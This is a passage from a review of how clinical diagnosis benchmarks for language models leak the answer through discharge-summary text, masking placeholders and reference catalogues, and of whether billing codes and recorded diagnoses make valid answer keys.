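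Hager and colleagues could automate more of the work because MIMIC-CDM covers only four diseases, which go by a manageable number of names. As a last step, they replaced any remaining mention of the main diagnosis with three underscores. MIMIC also uses three underscores in place of people's names, so a blank does not always mark a removed diagnosis. But the surrounding words often make the difference clear, as in "her chest X-ray showed ___", where a person's name would make no sense. Zhu and colleagues warn that such placeholders can themselves become a cue.

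Builders can also discard any text that names the diagnosis. DiagGym, a simulated clinic built from MIMIC-IV, checks short summaries this way after a language model writes them from the record. When Zhu and colleagues reproduced the procedure with a fairly small open model, the check rejected 34.6% of the summaries for stating the diagnosis, but 46.9% of those that passed still contained a diagnosis word. Some of those words probably refer to long-standing conditions, which the patient could have reported on arrival. Others may be part of a longer diagnosis whose exact name never appears.

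*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026), which uses 188 lung disease cases from outside MIMIC, relies on a language model to find leaks. Before the test begins, the model reads the patient's initial presentation and decides whether it directly states the confirmed diagnosis. If it does, the model returns the leaked phrase and the program deletes it. This should handle synonyms better than a fixed list does, but the model can return only one phrase, and its instruction covers only direct statements of the final diagnosis, so an indirect clue such as "She received ceftriaxone and azithromycin" would remain.

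The deletion step in VeriDx is a last check on cases that clinicians had already prepared. The clinicians had divided each case into three stages and checked every stage for diagnosis names, retrospective statements and confirmatory evidence that belonged in a later stage. If they could not avoid a leak, they revised the case or left it out. This review probably does more to control hindsight than the automatic deletion, but it would be the hardest part to repeat on a large database.

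Lu and colleagues went further than anyone else in removing phrases. They first had a model judge whether the diagnoses could be recovered, directly or partially, from the history, past illnesses or medicines, and excluded cases with too much overlap. A model then marked every phrase in the remaining notes that named or strongly revealed a diagnosis, and a program replaced each one with three underscores. The program started with the longest phrases, because replacing "kidney injury" first would turn "acute kidney injury" into "acute ___".

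In a final pass, the program searched the note for every candidate diagnosis on the model's answer sheet and blanked out exact matches, whether the candidate was right or wrong. If it had removed only the correct answers, a model could have identified them by checking which candidates never appeared in the text.

The final pass has two weaknesses. First, it ignores candidates of four characters or fewer, so it would not remove "COPD", the usual abbreviation for a chronic lung disease. A limit of this kind is reasonable, because a search for "AF" that ignores capital letters would also damage the word "after", and the earlier pass by the language model may catch many of the short names. Second, the program does not distinguish positive statements from negative ones. If pneumonia is one of the wrong candidates and the X-ray report reads "no pneumonia", the model under test receives "no ___"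 and loses the finding that should have let it reject pneumonia.

### Rewriting the history

For the rewritten histories in EDBench-CP, Wu and colleagues gave an open language model, Qwen 3.8 27B, the history from each discharge summary. They told it to keep the patient's story, including when the symptoms began, what they felt like, what made them better or worse, and which other symptoms the patient had or denied. It also had to keep past illnesses, medicines, risk factors and events before arrival. They told it to remove every test result, diagnosis and treatment from the current visit and anything about what happened afterwards, and not to invent anything.

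The model also had to list the types of information it had removed, but this was a poor check because its list sometimes indicated that all the leaks were gone when a leaking sentence was still there word for word. Wu and colleagues therefore added a rule-based detector that searched each new history for test results, working diagnoses, treatments and events in the emergency department. If it found any, the program identified the problem and prompted the model to rewrite the history, up to twice. Only 27 of the 9,302 encounters ended up without a usable history.

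Rewriting the note removes several kinds of leak at once, including the diagnosis itself ("pneumonia") and treatments that point to it ("she received ceftriaxone and azithromycin"). It also leaves readable prose without blanks. But the model that rewrites the note cannot restore a symptom the doctor left out because it turned out to be irrelevant, or identify which of the remaining details the doctor included because of the outcome.

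The rewritten history of the man with clots in his lungs records no earlier clots in the legs or lungs and no recent travel, immobility or injury. These are all risk factors for pulmonary embolism, and mentioning them suggests that a doctor was thinking about clots when questioning him or writing up the history. An experienced doctor might well ask about them whenever a patient has chest pain that worsens on breathing in, so the lines may be authentic. The instructions count them as negative findings from the patient's story, so the model was right to keep them, but they still hint at the diagnosis.

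### Filtering by time

Li and colleagues avoided these problems in EarlyDx by leaving out the current discharge summary and filtering everything else by time. A program can compare each record's time with the time of admission, so nobody has to decide which words might reveal the diagnosis.

The model's input often still contains the answer. Li and colleagues found the full title, or all of its main words, in the input for 43% of the diagnoses supported by the early evidence. The true share must be somewhat higher because their search did not recognise abbreviations. An emergency complaint can name the disease, as it did for the transferred man with "SAH", and so can a radiology report or a problem list from an earlier admission. An ECG machine also prints an interpretation with its tracing. If the invented patient's machine had printed "atrial fibrillation", that diagnosis would have changed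 from implicit to explicit.

Most of this is not leakage, since the staff had the same information when they admitted the patient. A time filter removes what they could not have known then, but the model may still be able to copy a diagnosis from the notes instead of working it out. A builder who wants to measure reasoning also has to account for copying, for example by scoring explicit and implicit diagnoses separately, as Li and colleagues did.

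Filtering notes by time also does not remove indirect clues to the answer. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) discusses this problem for a related task, predicting when patients will go home, where notes written before discharge may already contain plans for it. Time filters and deletion of obvious discharge terms catch overt leaks, but they do not systematically find these indirect signals. The paper proposes examining which parts of the text a model relies on, both before and after training it. In a diagnosis benchmark, the tests doctors have already ordered are a similar signal. A heart ultrasound from before admission, whatever its result, suggests that somebody suspected a heart problem.

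### The invented record before and after

The next table applies masking to the invented patient's history and hospital course, and rewriting to her history.

| Text | Version |
|---|---|
| History, original | Ms. ___ is a 78-year-old woman with three days of cough, fever and worsening breathlessness. She has had little to eat or drink since yesterday. In the emergency department her chest X-ray showed pneumonia and she received ceftriaxone and azithromycin. |
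| History, diagnosis masked | Ms. ___ is a 78-year-old woman with three days of cough, fever and worsening breathlessness. She has had little to eat or drink since yesterday. In the emergency department her chest X-ray showed ___ and she received ceftriaxone and azithromycin. |
| History, rewritten as at arrival | Ms. ___ is a 78-year-old woman with three days of cough, fever and worsening breathlessness. She has had little to eat or drink since yesterday. |
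| Hospital course, original | Pneumonia: improved on antibiotics. New atrial fibrillation: metoprolol for rate, apixaban to prevent stroke. Acute kidney injury: due to dehydration and ibuprofen, resolved with fluids. |
| Hospital course, diagnoses masked | ___: improved on antibiotics. New ___: metoprolol for rate, apixaban to prevent stroke. ___: due to dehydration and ibuprofen, resolved with fluids. |

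Masking removed the names of all three diagnoses but very little of the information that points to them. Any doctor could fill in the blank in the masked history, where a patient with fever, a cough and an abnormal chest X-ray receives two antibiotics commonly given together for pneumonia. The masked hospital course is hardly more difficult. A new condition treated with one drug to control the heart rate and another to prevent stroke is almost certainly atrial fibrillation, and ibuprofen and dehydration together are a well-known cause of kidney injury.

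The rewritten history is much better because a model now has to infer pneumonia from the cough and fever. Pneumonia is still the most likely explanation for her symptoms, as it would have been for the doctor who first saw her. Masking and rewriting both leave in the sentence about eating and drinking, and neither can detect whether the resident kept it because her kidneys later failed. EarlyDx would remove that sentence, but only by removing the whole history, including the three days of cough and fever.

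### What a doctor would have known

None of these methods should remove everything that helps to identify the disease. The invented patient has type 2 diabetes, which the staff could have known before they examined her. If the reference list includes long-standing conditions, as CliBench's does, diabetes is a correct answer that appears by name in her past history. It is still legitimate information, because every doctor on the ward knew it. Even if it were deleted, a model could infer it from the metformin among her home medicines. If the builder does not want to reward copying, it is better to leave diabetes in the text and exclude it from the score.

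Wu and colleagues instructed their model to keep findings from earlier admissions and earlier outpatient tests, even if they name a disease, and to make clear that they are old. The model under test has to request results from the current visit. For example, a weak heart on last year's ultrasound stays in the notes, but the same finding from this visit is given only on request.

This rule is clear enough for most sentences, but it is harder to apply to the many admissions for a sudden worsening of a disease the patient already has. Flare-ups of COPD, asthma and chronic heart failure are among the most common primary diagnoses in EDBench-CP and together account for 222 patients. When a patient with known COPD arrives short of breath, the past history already contains most of the words in the correct answer. The doctor still has to decide whether this is a flare-up, pneumonia or a heart attack,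 and needs to know about the COPD to do so. A program that masks every mention of the disease would make the case harder than it was in real life.

Excluding patients has a similar drawback. To deal with transfers, Hager and colleagues excluded patients whose history named the disease. That rule would also exclude a patient who had diverticulitis two years ago and now has it again, which is common. Lu and colleagues applied a broader filter before masking, in which even a partial clue in the history could exclude a case. Removing ordinary patients whose symptoms and past illnesses point towards the right diagnosis leaves a benchmark with a larger share of people whose history gives little indication of what is wrong.

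Builders sometimes remove legitimate information on purpose. If another hospital had already investigated the current illness, Wu and colleagues allowed the rewritten history to mention the transfer but not what that hospital found. The receiving doctor would normally have known those findings, so the case gives the model less information than the doctor had.

Whether a deletion loses evidence also depends on whether the model can request tests. When Wu and colleagues take the X-ray result out of the history, the model can get it back by ordering an X-ray. If a benchmark gave the model only the rewritten history, the same deletion would remove that evidence completely. The model then couldn't find the invented patient's atrial fibrillation, because nothing in her history mentions her heartbeat.

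## Does removing the diagnosis from the text solve the problem?

Removing the diagnosis makes a case slightly harder, but the remaining text still gives the model most of the help it gave before. The best measurement comes from HindAudit, in which Zhu and colleagues tested language models on different versions of the same emergency cases from MIMIC-IV. The models did much better with text from discharge summaries than with the information staff recorded at triage, and deleting the diagnosis terms did not narrow the gap. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from hindsight, because a doctor could have learned some of the same things by talking to the patient.

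### Four versions of the same patients

Zhu and colleagues started with 264,058 emergency or urgent admissions whose discharge summaries had a history, an examination and a discharge diagnosis. They excluded injuries, mental disorders, transfers and admissions that followed a procedure, and kept one admission per patient. They sorted the main diagnoses into groups of related ICD codes and took the 50 most common groups, with at most 600 patients in each. After a last check for patients whose diagnosis was already known on arrival, 27,489 admissions remained. They used about 80% of these for training and split the rest evenly between validation and testing.

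The main comparison uses 1,053 of the test patients. Each model read one version of a case and ranked the five most likely of the 50 groups. Its answer counted as correct if the group it ranked first was right, which would happen about 2% of the time by guessing. The table shows roughly what each version would contain for the invented patient with pneumonia.

| Version | Text for the invented patient | Mean accuracy of four models |
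|---|---|---|
| Sex and chief complaint | Female. Shortness of breath. | 25.2% |
| Presentation-time view: triage record, allergies, past medical and family history | Female. Shortness of breath. Temperature 38.4 °C, pulse 128, oxygen saturation 89%. High blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis. | 25.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary: a language model's account of the patient before arrival | A 78-year-old woman with three days of cough, fever and worsening breathlessness. She has had little to eat or drink since yesterday. High blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis. | 39.7% |
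| Discharge history: the discharge summary up to the physical examination | The same story and past illnesses, plus "her chest X-ray showed pneumonia and she received ceftriaxone and azithromycin". | 45.3% |

The four models were three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Microsoft's Phi-4, all small open models from 2024 that the team could run on its own server. Current models would probably score higher on every version, so the percentages are useful only for comparing one version with another. For all four models, the summary raised accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points over the presentation-time view, and the discharge history raised it by 18 to 21. Llama-3.1-8B, which the team added later, had larger gains of 16.7 and 22.1 points.

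The language model that wrote the summaries had instructions to leave out everything after the patient's arrival, including tests, treatments and any hint of a diagnosis. The models scored only 5.6 points lower with these summaries than with the full discharge history. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the account of the patient's illness before arrival, which benchmark builders usually regard as safe.

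The vital signs and past illnesses in the presentation-time view added almost nothing to the chief complaint. This is surprising, because a doctor would learn a good deal from a pulse of 128 and an oxygen saturation of 89%. Small models may be bad at using such numbers. If so, a stronger model might do better with the triage record, and the gap might be smaller.

### Deleting the names

Zhu and colleagues then deleted the diagnosis terms from all four versions. Accuracy fell by three to five points in each, but the summary's advantage over the presentation-time view rose slightly, from 14.2 to 14.8 points, and the discharge history's advantage rose from 19.8 to 20.3. The terms had helped the models about equally in every version, because triage complaints and lists of past illnesses also name diseases.

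A much simpler program gave the same result. The team trained a text classifier that counts words and two-word phrases, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and learns which are associated with each diagnosis group. It has no other medical knowledge. It identified the right group for 55.9% of the validation patients from the discharge history, and for 55.8% after the diagnosis words were removed. A similar classifier that used all the patients' real examination results was right for only 40.0%. At least for classifiers this simple, the opening of a discharge summary was a better guide to the diagnosis than the examination results were.

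The summaries in the main comparison had passed DiagGym's leakage filter, but nearly half of those that pass still contain a diagnosis word. Among the 1,760 test cases that passed, the word-counting classifier was right 49.1% of the time when given the summary and 35.7% when given the chief complaint.

To find out which words the classifier relied on, Zhu and colleagues removed whole classes of words from the summaries and retrained it. They removed diagnosis terms, then words about investigations, treatment, the hospital course and past history. Removing any one class changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. With all of them removed, the classifier was still right 49.9% of the time. The remaining text was mostly descriptions of symptoms, along with abbreviations and synonyms that the word lists had missed, such as "clots" for pulmonary embolism.

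Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented 68-year-old woman. Her triage record lists weakness, a fast pulse and low blood pressure, and she has a history of osteoarthritis. A summary written from her discharge record adds that she has had black, tarry stools for two days and takes ibuprofen every day for her knee. Both details point to bleeding in the gut, which ibuprofen is well known to cause, but neither is a diagnosis. A filter that looks for the name of the disease would let the summary through, and this would be reasonable because a doctor would want to know both facts.

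A search for exact labels can miss even direct statements of the diagnosis. *Note2Narr* expands counsellors' short notes about students into longer narratives. In an audit of its output for 224 students, an exact search found no label codes or complete labels. A looser search found the student's true condition close to its severity, as in "moderate depression", for 14 students, and phrases such as "diagnosed with" for 47.

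### When the blank becomes a clue

Many builders replace diagnosis terms with a placeholder instead of deleting them. In HindAudit, this made the cases easier for the word-counting classifier. Its accuracy on the summaries was 49.1% with the original text, 52.5% with placeholders and 49.5% with the terms deleted. For discharge histories, the figures were 55.9%, 57.4% and 55.8%.

This is probably because placeholders still show where the diagnosis was and how often the note mentioned it, which varies by disease. Suppose doctors tend to name asthma four or five times in the history, because the patient has had it for years, but name a bowel obstruction once at most. A classifier trained on masked notes can then treat five placeholders as evidence for asthma. Replacing every disease name with the same symbol also merges many words into one very frequent word, which makes the pattern easier to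 learn.

The language models were not trained on the masked notes, so they could not have learned such a pattern from them. Zhu and colleagues checked two of the models and found that the gap between the summary and the presentation-time view was almost the same whether the diagnosis was replaced with a placeholder or deleted (14.4 and 14.8 points for one model, 15.3 and 15.4 for the other). The artefact is therefore mainly a danger for benchmarks that include masked training cases, and for anyone who uses a trained classifier to check whether the masking has worked.

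A language model can also work out a masked word from the rest of the sentence. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* gives an example from a model that predicts whether patients will go home the day after spine surgery. The team identified the words that most influenced the model, masked those related to discharge in the training notes, and retrained it. In the sentence "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", they masked only "tomorrow", which is easy to guess. The team acknowledge that a language model may infer masked content from its context. After retraining, the model was more cautious and its probabilities were more accurate, but it was not consistently better at distinguishing patients who went home the next day from those who did not. It also found fewer of the patients who did.

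The same team's *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger apparent effect of masking, but its results before and after masking appear to come from different mixes of patients. The best of four classifiers found 82% of next-day discharges before this kind of masking, and three of the four found none afterwards. A classifier that predicts "stays" for everybody is right as often as patients stay. After masking, the three classifiers were right 96% of the time when they predicted "stays", so only about 4% of those patients can have gone home the next day, compared with 22% in the study's test set. Discharges that rare are hard to predict with or without masking, so the drop is poor evidence about what masking does.

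### Which results were planned in advance

Zhu and colleagues initially suspected the simulators that make up missing test results, and had not planned to compare versions of the case text. They registered each main test in advance by writing down the hypothesis, the measure and the rule for deciding the outcome. The first six registered tests all failed. Five concerned simulators, and the sixth tested whether the summaries reveal more about the diagnosis than the chief complaint does.

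The sixth test failed because it measured average probability instead of accuracy. The team had trained one classifier on summaries and another on chief complaints, and the average probabilities they gave to the correct diagnosis were almost identical, at 0.192 and 0.190. However, the summary classifier was 13.4 points more accurate, though it gave its answers lower probabilities. A classifier that gives the right disease 25% and every other disease less is correct, but it adds little to an average of probabilities. The team kept to their rule and reported the test as failed, with the difference in accuracy as a secondary result.

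The team found the gap between the four versions only afterwards, in exploratory analysis. To guard against a chance finding, they then registered a replication with the same four models on 1,091 validation patients, whose cases no language model had yet diagnosed in the study. It would succeed only if the models scored higher with both the summary and the discharge history than with the presentation-time view, and if each gap was statistically significant and at least five points wide. The replication succeeded, with gaps of 11.1 points for the summary (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 13.2) and 18.1 for the discharge history (15.8 to 20.3). This is good evidence that the gap is real in these records. It is weaker evidence about other hospitals, because the validation patients come from the same Boston database, and the team registered each test internally after seeing the result of the one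 before.

The replication did not test the effect of deleting diagnosis terms, so this finding remains exploratory. It is still fairly convincing, because it held on average across four language models and the word-counting classifier's results are consistent with it.

Another exploratory check tested whether format explained the gap. A summary is continuous prose, while the presentation-time view is closer to a form, and language models might read prose better. The team had the model that wrote the summaries rewrite each presentation-time view as a narrative, using the same instructions. This raised accuracy by 1.5 points and left most of the gap in place (13.2 points for the summary and 18.8 for the discharge history, averaged over five models). The narratives still contained less information than the summaries, so the check rules out prose style as the explanation but not the amount of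 detail.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. When the team reworded the instructions for one of the Qwen models, the summary's advantage fell from 14.9 to 10.0 points, and the discharge history's fell from 20.7 to 7.1. They tried only one alternative wording, and others could have given smaller or larger gaps.

### How much of the gap is hindsight?

The presentation-time view has no history of the present illness, because MIMIC-IV doesn't include the note the emergency doctor wrote at the time. A real emergency doctor would ask the invented patient how long she had been breathless and would learn about the cough and fever within a minute or two. The benchmark-style summary includes these facts, but the presentation-time view doesn't. The 14-point gap therefore reflects both ordinary history-taking and hindsight, and Zhu and colleagues present it as an upper bound on the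 effect of hindsight. Hindsight could account for most of the gap or almost none of it.

The presentation-time view also lacks information that a doctor would have had. Triage nurses describe complaints more briefly than discharge summaries do, the MIMIC team removed social history to protect patients, and the audit did not include the list of medicines taken at home. A fairer reconstruction of the moment of arrival would probably have made diagnosis easier and reduced the gap.

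The results for individual diseases do not settle the question. The summary helped most with conditions that doctors usually confirm by imaging or a procedure, raising accuracy by 48 points for intestinal obstruction, 45 for abdominal hernia, 34 for stroke caused by a blocked artery and 27 for bleeding in the gut. It gave no advantage for nausea, headache or unexplained chest pain, where the complaint and the diagnosis are practically the same. The larger gains could come from hindsight, if doctors who had already seen the scan selected the symptoms that fitted it. They could also come from honest history-taking, because a patient whose triage record reads "abdominal pain" may tell the doctor about vomiting and a swollen belly. Each disease group had only 10 to 31 patients, so the individual figures are rough.

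Most of the gap seems to come from the account of the current illness. Known long-term conditions, such as cancer or asthma, would be a more innocent explanation, since patients usually report them on arrival. But the presentation-time view already included past illnesses, and the models did no better with it than with the complaint alone. A long list of old diseases may also have made it harder for the models to identify the new one, however.

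To separate hindsight from ordinary history, researchers would have to compare the history in a discharge summary with the same patient's admission note from the first day. Until somebody does this on a large scale, HindAudit is strong evidence that deleting the names of diagnoses leaves extra information in the text, but only weak evidence that this information comes from hindsight.

### Higher scores, nearly the same ranking

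Many benchmarks let the model order tests before it answers, which might make up for a poor starting text. Zhu and colleagues tried this with six language models acting as agents. Each agent could request up to eight examinations from a list of blood and urine tests, the first imaging report and the admission examination, and received only real results from the record. On average, the agents were right in 30.7% of cases when they started from the presentation-time view, 37.9% from the summary and 43.2% from the discharge history. The gaps were smaller than for models that could only read, presumably because the test results supplied some of what the triage record lacked, but they appeared for all six agents.

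The ranking of the agents hardly changed. Of the 15 pairs among the six agents, 14 kept the same order whether the agents read the summary or the presentation-time view. The exception was Phi-4 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which were only 0.7 points apart on the summary. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total. Here it is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

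A benchmark with this problem can therefore still show that one model is much better than another, even if its scores overstate accuracy at the bedside. The six agents were easy to rank, though, because they ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters and 15 points separated the best from the worst on the summary. Developers often compare models that are only a point or two apart, and the order of those models could depend on which one makes better use of the clues in the text. The audit did not include enough closely matched agents to test this.

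The simulators mattered less than the case text, although Zhu and colleagues had suspected the simulators first. Even when given the final diagnosis, the simulators made up laboratory results that pointed to the true disease less clearly than the real results did. General-purpose models that were only prompted to act as simulators preserved 16% to 62% of the diagnostic information in real results, depending on the model and how this was measured, while models trained on hospital records preserved 70% to 84%. An exploratory analysis of 175 patients with diseases that blood and urine tests usually establish found one exception. When the simulator had the retrospective history and the diagnosis, one agent included the right diagnosis in its top five more often with made-up results than with real ones, by 8 percentage points. The simulator may have made the patients too typical. With the full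 information, it replaced 61% of the unexpectedly normal results with the abnormal values expected for the disease, compared with 39% when it knew only the sex and chief complaint. The audit covered only laboratory results, and a simulated imaging report would leave more room for hints about the diagnosis because it is free text.

### Leaks in rare-disease tests

HindAudit covers 50 common groups of diagnoses. *Auditing evaluation artifacts and data leakage* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers rare diseases. Zhu and colleagues report that it showed language models inferring diagnoses from treatments mentioned in retrospective clinical narratives. Treatments are likely to reveal rare diseases even more clearly than common ones. Doctors use ceftriaxone for many infections, but imiglucerase is an enzyme they give to people with Gaucher disease, an inherited disorder of fat storage. A note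 that mentions imiglucerase would probably still reveal the diagnosis after "Gaucher disease" was deleted.

With rare diseases, the answer can also leak through the reference material that a diagnostic system consults, even after every trace of the diagnosis is removed from the case. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured this using programs that contain no language model. The programs compare a patient's symptoms with disease profiles in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a public catalogue of symptoms, and rank the diseases by how well they match. The test patients come from published case reports, which the catalogue's curators also read to add symptoms to the profiles. A program may therefore compare a patient with a profile based partly on that patient.

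Ahmed and colleagues ranked the possible diseases for each of 991 patients from 154 publications twice, using the last release of the catalogue before it cited the patient's report and the first release that cited it. They scored each case by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct disease comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The average was 0.26 with the earlier release and 0.84 with the later one. When they removed from the later release everything that cited the report, the average fell to 0.05.

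The last figure is lower than the first because competing diseases had gained symptoms in the catalogue in the meantime, and because removing the report also deleted facts that other publications supported, leaving too little evidence for the correct disease. In an analysis limited to symptoms for which the report was the only source, the gain due to the report was 0.37, which is less than half of the 0.79 in the main analysis but still very large. Adding unrelated papers from the same period changed the score by only 0.002, so general growth of the catalogue does not explain the gain.

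*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports a similar test on 10,345 cases. Without the annotations that depended on the patient's own publication, the share of cases in which the program ranked the right disease first fell from 41.9% to 31.4% for the less rare diseases, from 49.4% to 25.6% for the rarest, and from 67.5% to 18.0% for diseases of unknown frequency. This test kept a symptom if another publication also supported it. A stricter version removed those symptoms too, and the share fell to 6.1% for the less rare diseases and 5.2% for the rarest. The program's real ability presumably lies in the wide range between the two versions' results.

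These programs have no information about a disease except its profile, so they must depend on it heavily. A language model has other knowledge and might lose less accuracy. But even when the test case is masked, the same kind of leak can occur whenever a model is allowed to search the medical literature or is given similar patients' notes as examples, as in some of the CliniBench experiments.

### Building better cases

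The most useful change would be to write cases from information that staff recorded when the patient arrived. If a benchmark builder needs the fuller history from the discharge summary, Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing a score for the presentation-time version beside the main one. For their four models, that would mean reporting 25.4% for the presentation-time version and 39.7% for the main one. Neither is the accuracy to expect in an emergency department, since the first version leaves out the patient's story and the second may include hindsight, but readers could see how much the score depends on the discharge summary's text.

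Builders who remove diagnosis terms should delete them rather than leave a blank, and should then check what is left. A word-counting classifier can do this and takes little compute. If it does much better with the cleaned text than with the chief complaint, the text still contains strong clues, and someone has to judge whether a doctor would have had them. The check should compare accuracy rather than raw probabilities, which hid a large difference in HindAudit's own registered test. If a benchmark simulates test results, its builders should also compare them with real ones and check whether the agents use them. One agent in HindAudit scored 19.6% without laboratory results and 20.7% with real ones, so its score could hardly have revealed a problem with the simulator.

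Tests of systems that search outside sources need further precautions. Ahmed and colleagues recommend keeping test patients out of the training data, removing case reports about those patients from the reference material, and limiting that material to what was known at the time of the diagnosis. The last two precautions would be too strict for a test of how useful a system is today, since a doctor may consult any published paper. They matter when a developer claims that the system can diagnose patients whose cases nobody has published.

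None of these steps would show how much of the history in a discharge summary reflects hindsight. To find out, researchers would need notes from the first hours of the stay, such as the emergency room notes in ER-Reason. They would also need to know when the doctor wrote each part, because even an emergency doctor may finish a note after the first results are back.

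## Are the recorded diagnoses the right answers?

Even a case with clean notes gives a misleading score if its reference diagnosis is wrong, incomplete or impossible to reach from the evidence. Hospital staff record diagnoses for billing and for the next doctor, so a test that uses one of their lists as its answer key will have the same gaps as the list.

There are four main sources. The last column shows what each might contain for the invented patient.

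| Source | Who decides, and when | Main weakness as an answer key | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital billing codes | Coders, from the signed notes | Mixes the new illness with old conditions and later complications | Pneumonia, atrial fibrillation, kidney injury, high blood pressure, diabetes, osteoarthritis |
| Written discharge diagnosis | Ward doctors, at discharge | Depends on results that nobody had at admission | Pneumonia, atrial fibrillation, kidney injury |
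| Emergency billing codes | Coders, after the patient leaves the department | Omits what doctors suspected and then excluded | Pneumonia, perhaps atrial fibrillation |
| New physician panel | Specialists, from the finished record | Expensive, and the panel never met the patient | The three discharge diagnoses, possibly sepsis |

Doctors could reasonably disagree about whether the invented patient has sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. She has an infection, a fever, a fast pulse, rapid breathing and failing kidneys. One specialist might call this sepsis, while another might blame the kidney failure on dehydration and ibuprofen, as her ward doctors did. Medicare usually pays a hospital more for sepsis than for pneumonia, so the hospital also has a reason to document sepsis whenever the chart supports it. A model that answered "sepsis" could therefore be marked right at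 one hospital and wrong at another that records diagnoses differently.

### Codes and written diagnoses

Hospital codes give the longest list of recorded diagnoses. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (Sarvari and Al-fagih, 2025) used them as the reference for 1,000 randomly chosen MIMIC-IV admissions, which averaged 14.4 codes each. Some codes recorded homelessness, unemployment or an instruction not to resuscitate. The codes also don't show when each problem began, so an infection that a patient caught on the ward looks the same as one that brought the patient to hospital.

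A model can score much higher when graded on written diagnoses than on codes. Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, gave five chatbots parts of the discharge summaries of 300 MIMIC-IV patients and asked for the primary diagnosis and its codes. Depending on the chatbot, the diagnosis agreed with the one in the doctors' notes for 79% to 90% of patients, but the codes were correct for only 15% to 45%.

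Much of this gap probably comes from the matching rules. A written answer only had to be similar in meaning to the reference, whereas a code had to match, and a chatbot can name the right disease but give the wrong code. The team had also converted some codes from the current version of the ICD to an older one. Coding habits seem to contribute too. General symptoms were among the ten most common code categories for all three chatbots the team checked, but not in the hospital's own codes. Once a doctor has named a disease, coders normally record it rather than its symptoms.

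For EarlyDx, Li and colleagues chose the emergency codes because these concern the visit rather than the whole stay. They also removed symptoms, administrative entries and overly vague titles, but some of the remaining diagnoses still don't explain why the patient came. In one published case, a 45-year-old man had trouble swallowing after radiotherapy, and the recorded diagnosis is thyroid cancer, which he already had. The answer "inflammation of the oesophagus caused by radiation" would explain the visit better but would be marked wrong.

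### Possibilities that leave no trace

A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain has to consider a heart attack and a clot in the lungs, even if the patient turns out to have neither. Once tests have ruled them out, there is no reason to list them on the bill or in the discharge diagnosis. A model that lists both at admission may therefore lose marks for doing what the doctor did.

EarlyDx shows how large this effect could be. Its reference has about 1.4 diagnoses per encounter, but an experienced clinician who read the same inputs for 1,000 encounters listed 2.6 on average. Some of the extra diagnoses were presumably mistakes. Others were dangerous conditions that a careful doctor would want to rule out, and we can't tell from the reference which are which. Li and colleagues point out that training a model on such labels rewards it for leaving out any dangerous condition that nobody has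 confirmed yet. They suggest letting models mark a diagnosis as suspected and giving them credit for doing so.

Sarvari and Al-fagih avoided the problem by not measuring precision. They argue that a well-reasoned diagnosis may be correct even if it is missing from the bill. This approach is fair to cautious models, but it hardly penalizes a model for a long list of guesses.

### What could anyone have known at admission?

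The opposite problem is a reference diagnosis that nobody could have made from the evidence in the case. Li and colleagues tried to find these by giving a language model, MiniMax M3, the recorded diagnoses and the evidence from before admission, and asking it to assess how well the evidence supported each diagnosis.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Share of 242,729 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | A specific early finding directly backs the diagnosis | Pneumonia, from the chest X-ray | 32.7% |
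| Partially supported | The evidence is indirect, such as a past illness or a home medicine | Diabetes, from metformin | 37.0% |
| Unsupported | The diagnosis cannot be derived from the input | An infection that a culture identified days later | 30.4% |

The main EarlyDx score counts only supported labels, and a second score also counts partially supported ones. For 22% of the encounters, no recorded diagnosis had even partial support. A benchmark that used all the emergency codes without checking their support would therefore contain many questions with no findable answer.

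However, "unsupported" means only that this input doesn't support the diagnosis, and the emergency doctor had more information. EarlyDx leaves out the history and the examination and usually lacks early laboratory results, so the auditor could class the invented patient's kidney injury as unsupported even though her doctors had read the creatinine result within hours. The audit also doesn't test whether a diagnosis is true, so a coder's mistake could pass if some early finding happened to fit it.

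The auditor's instructions were also looser than the published definition, because they allowed it to count a diagnosis as supported if the patient's presentation was "clearly consistent" with it, even without a confirming test. An auditor that already has the name of the disease will probably find fitting evidence more easily than a model that has to identify the disease.

Removing weakly supported labels changes what the benchmark tests. The model that Li and colleagues trained found 54% of the recorded cases of six dangerous conditions, including heart attack and sepsis, and 85% of the cases that the auditor had classed as supported. The second figure is a fairer measure of whether the model can read the available evidence. But emergency doctors often have to treat sepsis before a test confirms it, and the supported labels leave out many of those harder cases.

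Four clinicians then checked the auditor's classes on a random sample of 1,000 encounters. At least three of the four confirmed the class in 76% of cases, and individual clinicians agreed with the auditor 67% to 76% of the time. The clinicians also disagreed with one another, so even doctors evidently find it hard to distinguish direct from indirect evidence. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.51 to 0.64.

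The true agreement may be lower. According to the review protocol, the clinicians could see the auditor's verdict while rating it, which makes it easier to agree with a doubtful verdict. It also isn't certain which cases they reviewed, because the protocol says the cases came from the training data, while the results describe them as test encounters.

When Li and colleagues counted only the supported labels that at least three clinicians had confirmed, all five models they compared scored higher and their order stayed the same. The trained model's F1 rose from 0.563 to 0.697, and GPT-5.5's rose from 0.375 to 0.430. The unchanged order is reassuring, but the check could only remove labels from the answer key, so it can't show whether the auditor had wrongly rejected diagnoses that a doctor would have made.

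### When the judge excuses a miss

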